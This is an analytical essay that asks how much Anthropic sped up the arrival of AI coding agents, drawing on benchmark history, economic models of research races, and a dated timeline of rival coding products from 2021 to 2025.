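# Would AI coding agents have arrived as fast without Anthropic?

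## What a coding agent is and what "without Anthropic" could mean

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits its files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until a programming task is done. In 2024 such systems were mostly research demonstrations. By 2026 they were in mass use, and Anthropic had led much of the change with its Claude models and Claude Code tool. Whether coding agents would have arrived about as soon without Anthropic depends largely on what we imagine removing and what we count as arriving.

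### One bug fix, step by step

SymPy is a Python library for algebra. A user reported that one of its functions, `kernS`, crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The error message named the variable `kern`, which the function had used on this input without first assigning it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes the report as an example of a well-posed task for an agent.

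Autocomplete, the kind of AI coding aid that came first, is not much help here. It proposes the next few lines at the programmer's cursor, and the programmer still has to find the right place in the library. An agent starts from the bug report and a copy of the code, and might go like this:

1. The software around the model sends it the report and a list of available tools. The model's output is a request to search the library for `kernS`. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text.
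2. The model requests the file that contains the function, and the software adds the code to the text as well.
3. The model writes a short script that calls `kernS` on the failing input. The software runs it, and it crashes with the same error, which confirms the bug.
4. The model requests an edit, for instance moving the offending line to a place where `kern` always has a value.
5. The software runs the script again. If it still crashes, the new error message goes into the text and the model tries another edit. If it works, the model requests a run of the library's existing tests, in case the change broke something else, and then writes a closing message.

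Anthropic published a run in which its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model worked on another bug in roughly this order, taking 12 steps. Some tasks took more than 100.

A coding agent runs on a simple loop. In OpenAI's agent, as described in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), each pass through the model ends in either a final message or a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, appends the output to everything that came before, and sends the whole text back. Because the text keeps growing and every model has a maximum input length, the software must eventually replace the older part with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle as gathering context, acting and verifying, so by 2026 the two companies' agents ran essentially the same loop. The loop did not start with Anthropic, which built the agent for its 12-step run on an existing framework,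 SWE-Agent.

### Model, scaffold and training

This simple loop did not work earlier mostly because the model inside it was too weak. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. A model also gains little from an error message it cannot understand. In early experiments, sending error messages back to a model helped, but less than researchers had hoped, according to *Historical Foundations*, a set of University of Virginia course notes on coding agents.

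The software around the model is called the scaffold, or harness. It supplies the tools, selects the text the model is given and runs the loop. The scaffold can greatly affect results. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 solved anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% of an easier version of the same test, depending on the scaffold. But a good scaffold need not be hard to build. Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and put most of its effort into wording the tool descriptions and preventing common mistakes. For example, an edit goes through only if the text to be replaced occurs exactly once in the file. When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models in 2025, it kept those two tools and dropped a planning tool it had used in between.

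The remaining ingredient is training on tasks with verifiable rewards, which are based on results a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) showed the value of such checks by testing OpenAI's Codex model on 164 small programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem, and 70.2% with 100 attempts and unit tests to pick out a correct one. For many problems, it could produce a correct answer but rarely did. Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of check to make correct answers more common, by rewarding the attempts that pass. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics,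 where computers can check the answers.

Anthropic does not seem to have pioneered this last ingredient. Reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering. Willison (2025) pointed out at the time, in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, that OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and others had released reasoning models before Anthropic did. The order of release is weak evidence, though, because a lab can train a model on coding tests without selling the result as a reasoning model.

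### Anthropic's part

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Its first model to matter much for coding agents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of problems in an internal test of fixing bugs and adding features in open-source code, compared with 38% for the earlier and larger Claude 3 Opus. Claude Code, an agent that programmers run from the command line, came out as a limited preview on 24 February 2025 and became widely available on 22 May 2025, as MacRumors reported in *Claude 4 Debuts with Two New Models Focused on Coding and Reasoning*. In the preview announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic claimed that Sonnet had been the preferred model of developers worldwide since June 2024. Anthropic also supplied models for other companies' tools. For example, GitHub planned to run the coding agent in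 its Copilot product on Claude Sonnet 4, according to Anthropic. Removing Claude would therefore have affected other companies' products as well as Claude Code.

### Two yardsticks

Most of the evidence about who was ahead, and by how much, comes from two measures.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks drawn from the collection that Jimenez and colleagues built. Each task consists of a real issue from GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and the project as it stood before anyone fixed the problem. The agent's fix must pass the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and must not break the tests that passed all along. The agent sees none of these tests. In the SymPy example, the hidden test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` returns the right expression. To build the set, OpenAI had 93 programmers screen 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and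 unfair tests, with three people on each task. They rejected 68.3%. OpenAI's GPT-4o model scored 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one, so scores on the old set had been well below what models could do.

The screening was not enough in the long run. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not reliably solve, 59.4% of which had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also reproduce some of the human fixes or task descriptions from memory. By then the best score was 80.9%. The benchmark is a reasonable guide to how models ranked in 2024 and much of 2025, when scores were far below that ceiling, but a poor one afterwards.

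The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that an agent completes half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure is to time human experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve for its chance of success. Written out, with $t$ for the human time and $h$ for the horizon:

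$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours (it is usually several times faster than a person), or that it has even odds on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

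METR's older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of the best models in that update at about a working week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

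### Three ways to remove Anthropic

The phrase "without Anthropic" can describe at least three different worlds, and evidence about one of them may say little about the others.

The most natural reading of "without Anthropic" is that nobody ever founded the company. Its people would still have been somewhere, so this scenario involves more than removing one name from today's list of AI labs. Some of them had worked at OpenAI on Codex, the model behind the autocomplete tool GitHub Copilot. Of the 58 authors on the 2021 Codex paper, four are listed with Anthropic as their affiliation and a note that they did the work while at OpenAI: Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Nicholas Joseph. Amodei, Kaplan and McCandlish were among Anthropic's founders, and Joseph was on its staff by the time the paper came out. The paper marks Kaplan as one of six equal contributors at the head of the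 author list, and it extends to code a finding from his earlier work, that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth power law as the model grows.

Some of the people who built Anthropic had worked on code models at OpenAI. Had they stayed, OpenAI would have been a stronger lab, though it is hard to say by how much. They were only four of the 58 people on the author list, the list does not show who did what, and they might have left anyway for Google or another new company. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, also on the list, later left OpenAI and founded their own companies. In any of these cases, their skills would have gone to another lab, and presumably so would much of the money that investors put into Anthropic. But the other labs would also have had one fewer serious competitor to worry about.

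A narrower change leaves Anthropic in place but removes its preference for coding. It still competes for researchers, chips and customers, but spends its effort on something else. This is plausible because the emphasis was partly a choice. In its February 2025 announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had optimised somewhat less for mathematics and programming contests and more for the tasks businesses bring to a model, and that it hoped to learn from Claude Code how developers work so as to improve later models. Even so, Anthropic probably would not have moved far from coding, since any lab could see that code can be checked automatically and that customers will pay for it.

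The third possibility is artificial, with every Claude model vanishing on a given date and everything else staying as it was. Its appeal is that one can calculate the delay in benchmark progress. The frontier is the record of the best benchmark results over time. Deleting Anthropic's models from that record gives the frontier without Anthropic, which can be compared with the actual one to see how much later it reaches each level. The choice of date matters a great deal. If Claude disappears in June 2024, Claude Code never comes out. If it disappears in January 2026, programmers switch to rival agents already on sale, and rival companies keep whatever they learned from Claude.

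The calculation also leaves every other lab's releases unchanged, which is a weakness. Anthropic's presence may have changed how hard rivals worked on coding, or what they worked on (the reaction effect). If OpenAI and Google hurried because Claude was ahead, their own releases would have come later without Anthropic, and the calculation understates its importance. If they would instead have picked up Anthropic's customers, staff and funding and moved faster, the calculation overstates it.

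### What exactly would have come later

"Coding agents arrived" can also refer to any of three events. The first is capability, when some model in some scaffold can fix a given share of real bugs. The second is the product form, when an ordinary programmer can install a tool and hand it a task. The third is mass adoption, when large numbers of programmers do this as part of their normal work.

These came at different times and for different reasons. Before Anthropic had released any coding agent, it reported that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 49% on SWE-bench Verified, against a previous best of 45%. Capability depends mainly on training, which takes large amounts of computing power and many months. A product form is much easier to copy once suitable models exist; OpenAI's command-line agent, which Bolin dates to April 2025, followed the Claude Code preview by about two months.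 Adoption depends on price, reliability, habit and whether employers allow it. Anthropic could have made no difference to the date of one of these and a large difference to another, so the speed-up, the number of months by which a milestone came earlier than it would have without Anthropic, has to be estimated for a specific milestone.

### Holding a lead and causing a speed-up

Suppose there are only two labs, A and B. The time horizon of each lab's best model doubles every 3.6 months, and B is always three weeks behind A. When A reaches 40 hours, B is at about 35. Over a year, both time horizons grow about tenfold. A has the better model all year, so it tops every ranking, and customers who want the best model buy from A. If A didn't exist and B were unchanged, the first 40-hour model would arrive three weeks later.

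In general, if the doubling time is $d$ and the two horizons are $H_A$ and $H_B$, the lead in calendar time is

$$L = d \cdot \log_2\left(\frac{H_A}{H_B}\right)$$

At this pace, a time horizon 1.5 times as long as the rival's is a lead of about two months, and one twice as long is a lead of 3.6 months, so even a large lead in performance can be a short lead in time. The formula assumes a steady trend, but the same multiple can represent very different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

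The example also assumes that A's actions don't affect B. Suppose instead that B had no plans for a coding agent, saw A's succeed, and shipped its own two months later. The observed gap is two months, but the speed-up could be a year, because we don't know when B would have started on its own. If B's agent was nearly finished and A's launch changed nothing, the speed-up is about two months. The release dates are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about what B was doing before A's launch, and why.

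## What economic models of research races predict

In the two-lab example, the answer depended on when B would have shipped its agent if A had never existed, which nobody can observe. Sociologists and historians have spent a century studying how far behind the second inventor usually is, and economists have modeled how firms behave when they race for the same prize. Neither body of work gives an estimate of that lag for coding agents, but together they show which facts would make it long or short.

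### Multiple discovery

On 14 February 1876 Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone, a few hours ahead of Elisha Gray, who had worked on one independently. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples. Famous examples include calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 in 1922. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on the sociologist Robert Merton's work, quotes him as arguing in 1961 that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", so that a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining.

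*The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (Lemley 2011) extended the argument to the steam engine, the steamboat and other landmark technologies. Lemley, a patent scholar at Stanford, gives several reasons why inventors converge on the same invention. Many people notice the same demand at once, or a constraint loosens for everybody, as when batteries suddenly become cheap. Inventors also draw on the same stock of knowledge, and most inventions are one step in a long series and tend to come soon after the previous step.

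Coding agents fit this description rather well, since the loop was public and mostly needed stronger models to work well. Once several labs had such models, we would expect several of them to build agents at about the same time, with or without Anthropic.

Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists of multiples show that two people can have the same idea, but not how often they do, because the compilers never counted the ideas that only one person had. Studies that count those ideas too find much lower figures. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in a shared database before publication, more than one team worked independently on about 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists implies a rate of about 2.5% per project. The US patent office issued 1,329 decisions on competing claims to the same invention between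 1998 and 2014, against some 6.3 million successful applications, or 0.02%.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long it would take somebody else to make the same discovery. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2 to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 to 67%. Taken literally, that means most discoveries would go at least two decades without a second discoverer.

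However, most discoveries are also unimportant, and important ones attract more people. Proteins with several discoverers earned 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the rest. At a 10% yearly chance of rediscovery, the probability that an idea stays undiscovered for 20 years drops to 12%. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers only important inventions. Of about 190 from 1800 to 1970, 105 involved some kind of multiple effort and 72 had multiple successes or near-successes.

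Potter's sample is probably more relevant, since people would expect a tool that fixes bugs by itself to be valuable before it exists. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. But "multiple" is a loose category. Potter counts the transistor because Julius Lilienfeld patented a similar concept in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs filed, although Lilienfeld likely never built one. He also mentions more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831. Someone else would clearly have invented the reaper, but it could have taken one year or 30, so these data are very coarse for a question about months.

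A related dispute is over what counts as the same invention. In an exchange on the patent-law site IPWatchdog, Howells and Katznelson objected that many of Lemley's examples are sequences of related but different inventions. The more broadly an invention is described, the more people can be said to have invented it. An agent that programmers trust with a two-hour task may have had fewer inventors than "an AI that writes code," which had many.

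Multiples also don't show that a discovery was inevitable. Simonton found in *Independent Discovery in Science and Technology* (1978) that a simple chance model reproduces almost all the variation in the Ogburn-Thomas and Merton lists. In this model, the number of people who succeed at a given discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual description of rare independent events. If the average is one success per potential discovery, 26% of potential discoveries have two or more discoverers, 37% have exactly one, and 37% have none. Historians see many multiples but not the potential discoveries that nobody made. Simonton concluded that the data fit neither the great-genius theory nor the theory that social conditions determine everything.

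In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton noted that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He wrote that if the number of people working on a problem falls far enough, its solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. So it matters a good deal how many labs were seriously trying to build coding agents, and how good those labs were.

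Politics has sometimes cut scientific communities off from each other, which comes closer to an experiment. Clancy describes how, during the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85% from their prewar level, and the two sides' research topics grew less similar each year. In the Cold War, an American mathematician spent 20 years stuck on a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had worked on extensively. Removing one group's work can therefore leave a long gap. But AI labs are far less isolated. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and can try each other's products on the day of release, which should shorten the gap between the first lab and the second.

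### A simple race

A small model makes the reasoning about months explicit. Take some milestone, say an agent that fixes half the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose it becomes feasible for everyone at a shared date $T_0$, when chips, published methods and base models are good enough. Each lab then needs a further lag to get there. The lags are independent and exponential, which means that a lab with rate $r$ has the same chance of succeeding in every month it has not yet succeeded, and that its average lag is $1/r$. (Clancy's 20-year calculation makes the same assumption with years in place of months.)

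When several independent labs race, their rates add up. If the total rate is $R$, the first lab arrives on average $1/R$ after $T_0$. Take away Anthropic, with rate $a$, and the average becomes $1/(R-a)$. The expected delay is

$$D = \frac{1}{R-a} - \frac{1}{R} = \frac{a}{R}\cdot\frac{1}{R-a}$$

Here $a/R$ is the probability that Anthropic is first, and $1/(R-a)$ is the average further wait for the next lab. If Anthropic isn't first, removing it doesn't change the arrival date.

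Suppose Anthropic and three rivals each have a mean lag of 12 months. Each lab's rate is then 1/12 per month, so $R = 4/12$ and the milestone arrives after 3 months on average. Without Anthropic, $R = 3/12$ and the average wait is 4 months, one month longer.

If Anthropic is three times as fast, with a mean lag of 4 months, its rate equals that of the three rivals combined. Merton similarly described a scientific genius as equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists. The milestone then arrives after 2 months with Anthropic and 4 months without it. The table adds two variations, with all times in months after $T_0$.

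| Assumptions | First arrival with Anthropic | First arrival without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three rivals and Anthropic, all with mean lag 12 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Anthropic's mean lag is 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Anthropic's mean lag is 4, and rivals would work at 80% of their rate without it | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Anthropic's mean lag is 4, and the three rivals share one bet and move as one lab with mean lag 12 | 3 | 12 | 9 |

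These are illustrations and not estimates. The 12 months is a round number that keeps the arithmetic easy.

The delay from removing Anthropic depends heavily on the number of independent rivals. If every mean lag stays at 12 months, as in the top row, the delay is 6 months with one rival, 2 months with two, and less than two weeks with five. The shared bet lengthens the delay so much because three labs that all wait for the same approach to work count as one lab in the formula, however many researchers they employ. If only two of the three share the bet, the delay is 3.6 months.

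Labs could make the same bet because their researchers trained in the same places and read the same results, or because they copied the leader's strategy, including its mistakes. OpenAI's bet on multimodal agents may be an example, if other labs made it too. Openness helps a lab catch up quickly, but it also makes labs more likely to pursue the same approach, so it is unclear whether a close-knit field has more redundancy than a scattered one.

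The expected delay of 2 months for a fast Anthropic is an average over the races it wins and the races it loses. In half of all races a rival gets there first and the delay is zero, and in the other half it averages 4 months. If we know that Anthropic was first to the milestone, the expected delay is therefore 4 months. It would also be 4 months if Anthropic were only as fast as the others, because Anthropic's speed affects its chance of winning, but once it has won, the delay depends only on the rivals' speed.

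The next lab's arrival date may not measure how long the wait would have been without Anthropic, because the rival may have been reacting to Anthropic's agent, as in the two-lab example. If seeing that agent tripled the rivals' rate, they would arrive after about 1.3 months instead of the 4 they would have needed on their own.

The exponential assumption is also doubtful, because it implies that a lab six months into a project is no closer to finishing than on the first day, which is a poor description of training a model. If each lab's lag is instead spread evenly between 9 and 15 months, the mean is still 12, but removing one of four equal labs delays the expected arrival by only 0.3 months, or about nine days. The delay depends on how widely the lags are spread, and any time that every lab needs belongs in $T_0$. But if Anthropic's research or products brought $T_0$ itself forward, say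 by showing everyone how to train for coding, agents arrived a full month sooner for each month that $T_0$ moved.

### Would rivals have worked as hard?

The third row of the table assumed that rivals would slow down without Anthropic, but they could also have sped up. If they had picked up its staff and funding and worked 20% faster, the 2-month delay would shrink to 1.3 months. If they had doubled their rate, it would vanish. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how competition affects firms' incentives using models of patent races, where the first firm to invent something takes the whole prize. The two classic papers reach opposite conclusions about whether having fewer rivals makes a firm speed up or slow down.

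In both of them a firm that spends $x$ gets a success rate $h(x)$. Write $V$ for the value of the prize and $q$ for the combined rate of the firm's rivals, and leave out discounting. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, the firm pays everything at the start, so its expected profit is

$$\frac{V\,h(x)}{h(x)+q} - x$$

An extra rival lowers the chance that the money will ever pay off, and in a race between similar firms each one responds by spending less. Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption in their reformulation of Loury's model. Firms now pay $x$ per month until somebody wins, which gives

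$$\frac{V\,h(x) - x}{h(x)+q}$$

minus a fixed entry cost that does not affect the choice of $x$. Now an extra rival makes each firm spend more. What tempts a firm to spend is the difference between winning today and still being in the race tomorrow. With more rivals around, still being in the race is worth less, so winning today is worth more by comparison.

Suppose $h$ grows with the square root of spending and there are four equal labs with mean lags of 12 months, as in the top row of the table. If one is removed and the others don't react, the delay is 1 month. Under Loury's assumption, each remaining lab works about 9% faster and the delay is 0.7 months. Under Lee and Wilde's, each works about 7% slower and the delay is 1.3 months. The reaction therefore changes the delay by about a third in either direction, which is modest compared with the effect of a shared bet.

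AI development has features of both models. A lab commits to data centers years ahead, which looks like Loury's up-front payment. It can also move researchers and computing time between projects within weeks, which is closer to Lee and Wilde's model. For effort on coding alone, Lee and Wilde's model seems to fit better, so I lean towards thinking that competition raised rivals' effort. But neither model fits the market very well, because the race doesn't end when one lab ships an agent. The others can still sell theirs, and the next model may put them ahead.

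*Competition and Innovation* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, examines a market of this kind, in which firms keep overtaking each other. Using data on British firms, it found that innovation first rises with competition and then falls, in an inverted U. The paper's explanation is that when two firms are level, fierce competition leaves both with thin profits, which they can escape by innovating. A firm that is far behind has less reason to innovate, because catching up would only earn it the same thin profits. On this account, Anthropic would have spurred labs that were about level with it and perhaps discouraged those well behind. However, the paper measured competition by profit margins across whole industries, so it is only weak evidence about the effect of one additional AI lab.

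Historical evidence on racing is mixed too. Lemley suggests that the fear of losing to a competitor can speed up invention, but he says the evidence for this from the history of major inventions is far from uniform. Some leaders also delayed their rivals. According to Lemley, the Wright brothers used patent lawsuits to hold up better aircraft by other builders for over a decade.

All of these models assume that firms know what the prize is worth. They therefore leave out what rivals learned from Anthropic's success about how much programmers would pay for an agent, which may have been the largest reaction effect. A lab that had put the market at a tenth of its real size might have assigned only a handful of people to it, and its rate would then have been far below 80% of what it was. This effect would be small if rivals already knew that coding was valuable, and they had at least some idea,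 because GitHub had been selling its AI assistant, Copilot, to programmers for years.

### What one would need to know

To put numbers into the formula, we would need to know how close other labs were to each milestone before Anthropic reached it. The dates of their own products and benchmark records that exclude Anthropic's models help, provided the rivals weren't already copying. We would also need to know whether those labs were pursuing different approaches or waiting on the same one, since this alone changed the delay from 2 months to 9.

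Estimating the size and direction of the reaction effect requires evidence of what rivals planned before Claude took the lead and what they changed afterwards. Experiments can help show how much of an agent's performance came from ingredients that every lab had, and how much from something particular to Anthropic. The effect on adoption also depends on how readily programmers switch to another agent when Claude is unavailable. Anyone who gives a personal estimate of the speed-up in months is guessing at most of these quantities, usually without stating them.

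## Coding agents from other companies, 2021 to 2025

A product that another company announced before the Claude Code preview of 24 February 2025 cannot be a copy of it, so release dates offer a simple way to check whether coding agents were Anthropic's idea. They are weaker evidence of how good the agents were. Many companies that built agents in these years did not train the main model inside them, and by late 2024 several were using Claude.

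### From autocomplete to the terminal

Microsoft's GitHub previewed Copilot in 2021 and launched it generally in June 2022, according to Neowin's *GitHub Copilot Workspace announced; available as a technical preview*. Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model, which was also opened to outside developers in August 2021. Both products turned text into code, but the programmer had to run the code and deal with the errors.

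GitHub (2023) announced the next version, Copilot X, on 22 March 2023. It used GPT-4 and added a chat window and support for pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that maintainers review before merging. Anthropic had released its first Claude model only eight days earlier, so it can hardly have influenced Copilot X.

Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program, at the end of March 2023. The user typed in a goal, GPT-4 broke it into subtasks, and the program worked through them, without human approval if the user chose. It could write and run code, though it was not specifically a programming tool. It became famous within weeks, but users soon found that it often got stuck in loops. The idea of letting a model run by itself was therefore widely known almost two years before Claude Code.

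Aider, which the programmer Paul Gauthier started in 2023, is a closer predecessor of Claude Code. A programmer opens it in the terminal, inside a project, and types a request. Aider sends the model the relevant files, applies the edits that come back, and saves each change as a separate commit in the version-control system Git, so bad edits are easy to undo. It first ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the user still chose which files the model could edit and decided what to do after each change. Claude Code later left most of those decisions to the model, but Aider could already edit a real codebase on request from the terminal without using Claude.

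### Devin, Copilot Workspace and Genie

On 12 March 2024 the startup Cognition announced Devin, a full coding agent. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) described a system with its own command line, code editor and browser, which could take a link to a GitHub issue and handle the issue itself. According to a Forbes profile on Magzter, Devin completed its first major task in late 2023, when it got Cognition's data server running again by deleting a faulty system file that the team had overlooked.

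To test Devin on SWE-bench, Cognition gave it the text of each issue, a copy of the repository and 45 minutes. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) reports that Devin fixed 79 of 570 issues, or 13.86%. In one successful run, Devin copied an incorrect line from the bug report, ran the tests, saw them fail and corrected the line. Of the passing runs, 72% took more than ten minutes, which suggests that repeated attempts helped. The previous record was Claude 2's 1.96%, but Claude 2 had to write its fixes without exploring the repository or running anything, so the difference in scores reflects Devin's ability to test and revise its code as much as the model.

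Wu did not name the model behind Devin, but VentureBeat (2024) reported that it was OpenAI's GPT-4. This is plausible because Anthropic released Claude 3, its first model of comparable strength, only eight days before Devin launched. Anthropic therefore probably contributed nothing to the launch of the first well-known coding agent. But people who wanted to use Devin had to join a waitlist.

GitHub followed on 29 April 2024 with a preview of Copilot Workspace, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Natural Language Coding Advances with Technical Preview of GitHub Copilot Workspace* (2024). Workspace started from an issue, described how the code behaved and how it should behave, drafted a file-by-file plan of changes, and then wrote the code. The user could correct it at two points, which made it less autonomous than Devin. GitHub chose GPT-4 Turbo after extensive experiments, according to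 Maginative's *GitHub Unveils Copilot Workspace*. That choice is weak evidence about which model was best, because Microsoft, which owned GitHub, was also OpenAI's largest investor. GitHub (2024) did not open the preview to all paying Copilot customers until the end of December.

Cosine, another startup, announced Genie on 12 August 2024. Cosine's *Technical Report* describes a loop of planning, finding the relevant code, writing and running, and says that this loop was not new. The company focused on training instead. It reconstructed how human engineers had arrived at their changes and used the result to fine-tune an OpenAI model, which the podcast Latent Space identified as GPT-4o. Because published code nearly always works, the first version of Genie had been trained on few examples of errors and handled its own mistakes poorly. Cosine then had it attempt tasks with known solutions. When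 it failed, the company added an example of how to get from the failed attempt to the correct code, and trained the next version on those examples too.

Cosine's Genie solved 30.08% of the full SWE-bench, up from the previous best of 19%, and 44% of SWE-bench Verified. It never appeared on the official leaderboard because Cosine refused to submit the record of the model's working, although it published the final patches for others to check. *Introducing Genie, an AI software engineering model* (Pullen, 2024) gives Devin a "comparable" score of 3.44%, which is the result if every issue that Cognition left untested counts as a failure. This comparison was careless, because Cognition had drawn its issues at random and Devin would probably have scored between 11 and 17% on the full set.

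Pullen attributed the slow arrival of agents to the limits of the models. He presented plans for something like Genie at a university event in London in December 2022, but the models of the day could take in only about 4,000 tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word), and he did not think anyone could credibly build it. By 2024, he wrote, GPT-4 in an agent loop solved only 12 to 15% of SWE-bench, and everyone in the field was held back by the same limit on model intelligence. Most of these startups were therefore betting on a better base model. The independent competitors were the labs that could train one, which in 2024 mostly meant OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

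### Agents in the editor

The next products reached many more people. Codeium, which sold AI autocomplete, released an editor called Windsurf in November 2024 (Cognition, *Changelist*, 2024). Cognition bought the business in 2025 and now hosts its old posts. Windsurf's agent, Cascade, could search a codebase, edit several files and run terminal commands while the programmer watched and stepped in.

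Cursor, a rival editor, added its agent on 24 November. *New Composer UI, Agent, Commit Messages* (2024) describes it in one line as an early version that can choose its own context and use the terminal. The next release added a setting called "Yolo Mode", which let the agent run commands without asking. The agent could also now read exit codes to see whether commands had worked, and fix errors that automatic code checks reported.

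Google announced Jules on 11 December 2024. *The next chapter of the Gemini era for developers* (Basu Mallick and Korevec, 2024) described it as an agent built on Gemini 2.0 that worked in the background on Python and JavaScript tasks, wrote a plan, changed the files and prepared a pull request. At first, only selected testers could use it. In the same post, Google reported that its small Gemini 2.0 Flash model scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 49%. But the agent Google used for the test sampled hundreds of candidate fixes and chose among them using the project's existing tests and Gemini's own evaluations. This is a legitimate way to get a high score, but it would be expensive to offer to every user.

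On 6 February 2025, 18 days before the Claude Code preview, GitHub released a preview of an agent mode for Copilot. It edited files, detected errors in its own work and tried again, and required approval before running commands. Users picked the model from a menu that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GitHub had started offering Claude in Copilot in October 2024, despite Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, presumably because customers wanted it.

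Releases came faster after Claude Code. OpenAI released Codex CLI, an open-source agent for the terminal, on 16 April 2025, and a separate agent that worked on tasks in the cloud, also called Codex, on 16 May. On 19 May, GitHub announced a coding agent that takes issues and returns pull requests. Google opened Jules, now running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, to everyone on 20 May (Korevec, 2025, *Build with Jules, your asynchronous coding agent*), and released Gemini CLI, its terminal agent, on 25 June.

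The four releases between 16 and 22 May, the last being Claude Code's general release, fell close together mostly because Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all held developer conferences that week. The timing doesn't show that other companies were rushing to follow Claude Code, because an agent takes more than a few days to build.

### The record in one table

The Claude Code preview separates the earlier products from the later ones. The last column refers to the launch only.

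| Launch | Product | What it did by itself | Model at launch | On Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (preview) | GitHub Copilot | Suggested the next lines | OpenAI Codex | No |
| August 2021 | OpenAI Codex, for developers | Turned a description into code | OpenAI Codex | No |
| March 2023 | AutoGPT | Set its own subtasks and acted on them | GPT-4 | No |
| 2023 | Aider | Edited files, one request at a time | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No |
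| 12 March 2024 | Devin | Whole task, in its own sandbox | GPT-4, according to VentureBeat | Apparently not |
| 29 April 2024 | Copilot Workspace | Plan and edits, with the user steering twice | GPT-4 Turbo | No |
| 12 August 2024 | Genie | Whole task | Fine-tuned GPT-4o | No |
| November 2024 | Windsurf | Multi-file edits and commands, with the user watching | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and in-house models | Partly |
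| 24 November 2024 | Cursor's agent | Chose its context, edited, used the terminal | Claude | Yes |
| 11 December 2024 | Jules, for testers | Whole task, in the background | Gemini 2.0 | No |
| 6 February 2025 | Copilot agent mode | Edited and repaired its own errors, asked before commands | User's choice, including Claude and GPT-4o | Optional |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Code preview | Whole task, in the terminal, with permission for risky steps | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes |
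| 16 April 2025 | Codex CLI | Whole task, in the terminal, with adjustable permissions | OpenAI o4-mini | No |
| 16 May 2025 | Codex in the cloud | Whole task, in the background | codex-1, a version of OpenAI's o3 | No |
| 19 May 2025 | Copilot coding agent | Issue to pull request, in the background | Claude Sonnet 4, by Anthropic's account of GitHub's plans | Yes |
| 20 May 2025 | Jules, public beta | Whole task, in the background | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
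| 25 June 2025 | Gemini CLI | Whole task, in the terminal | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |

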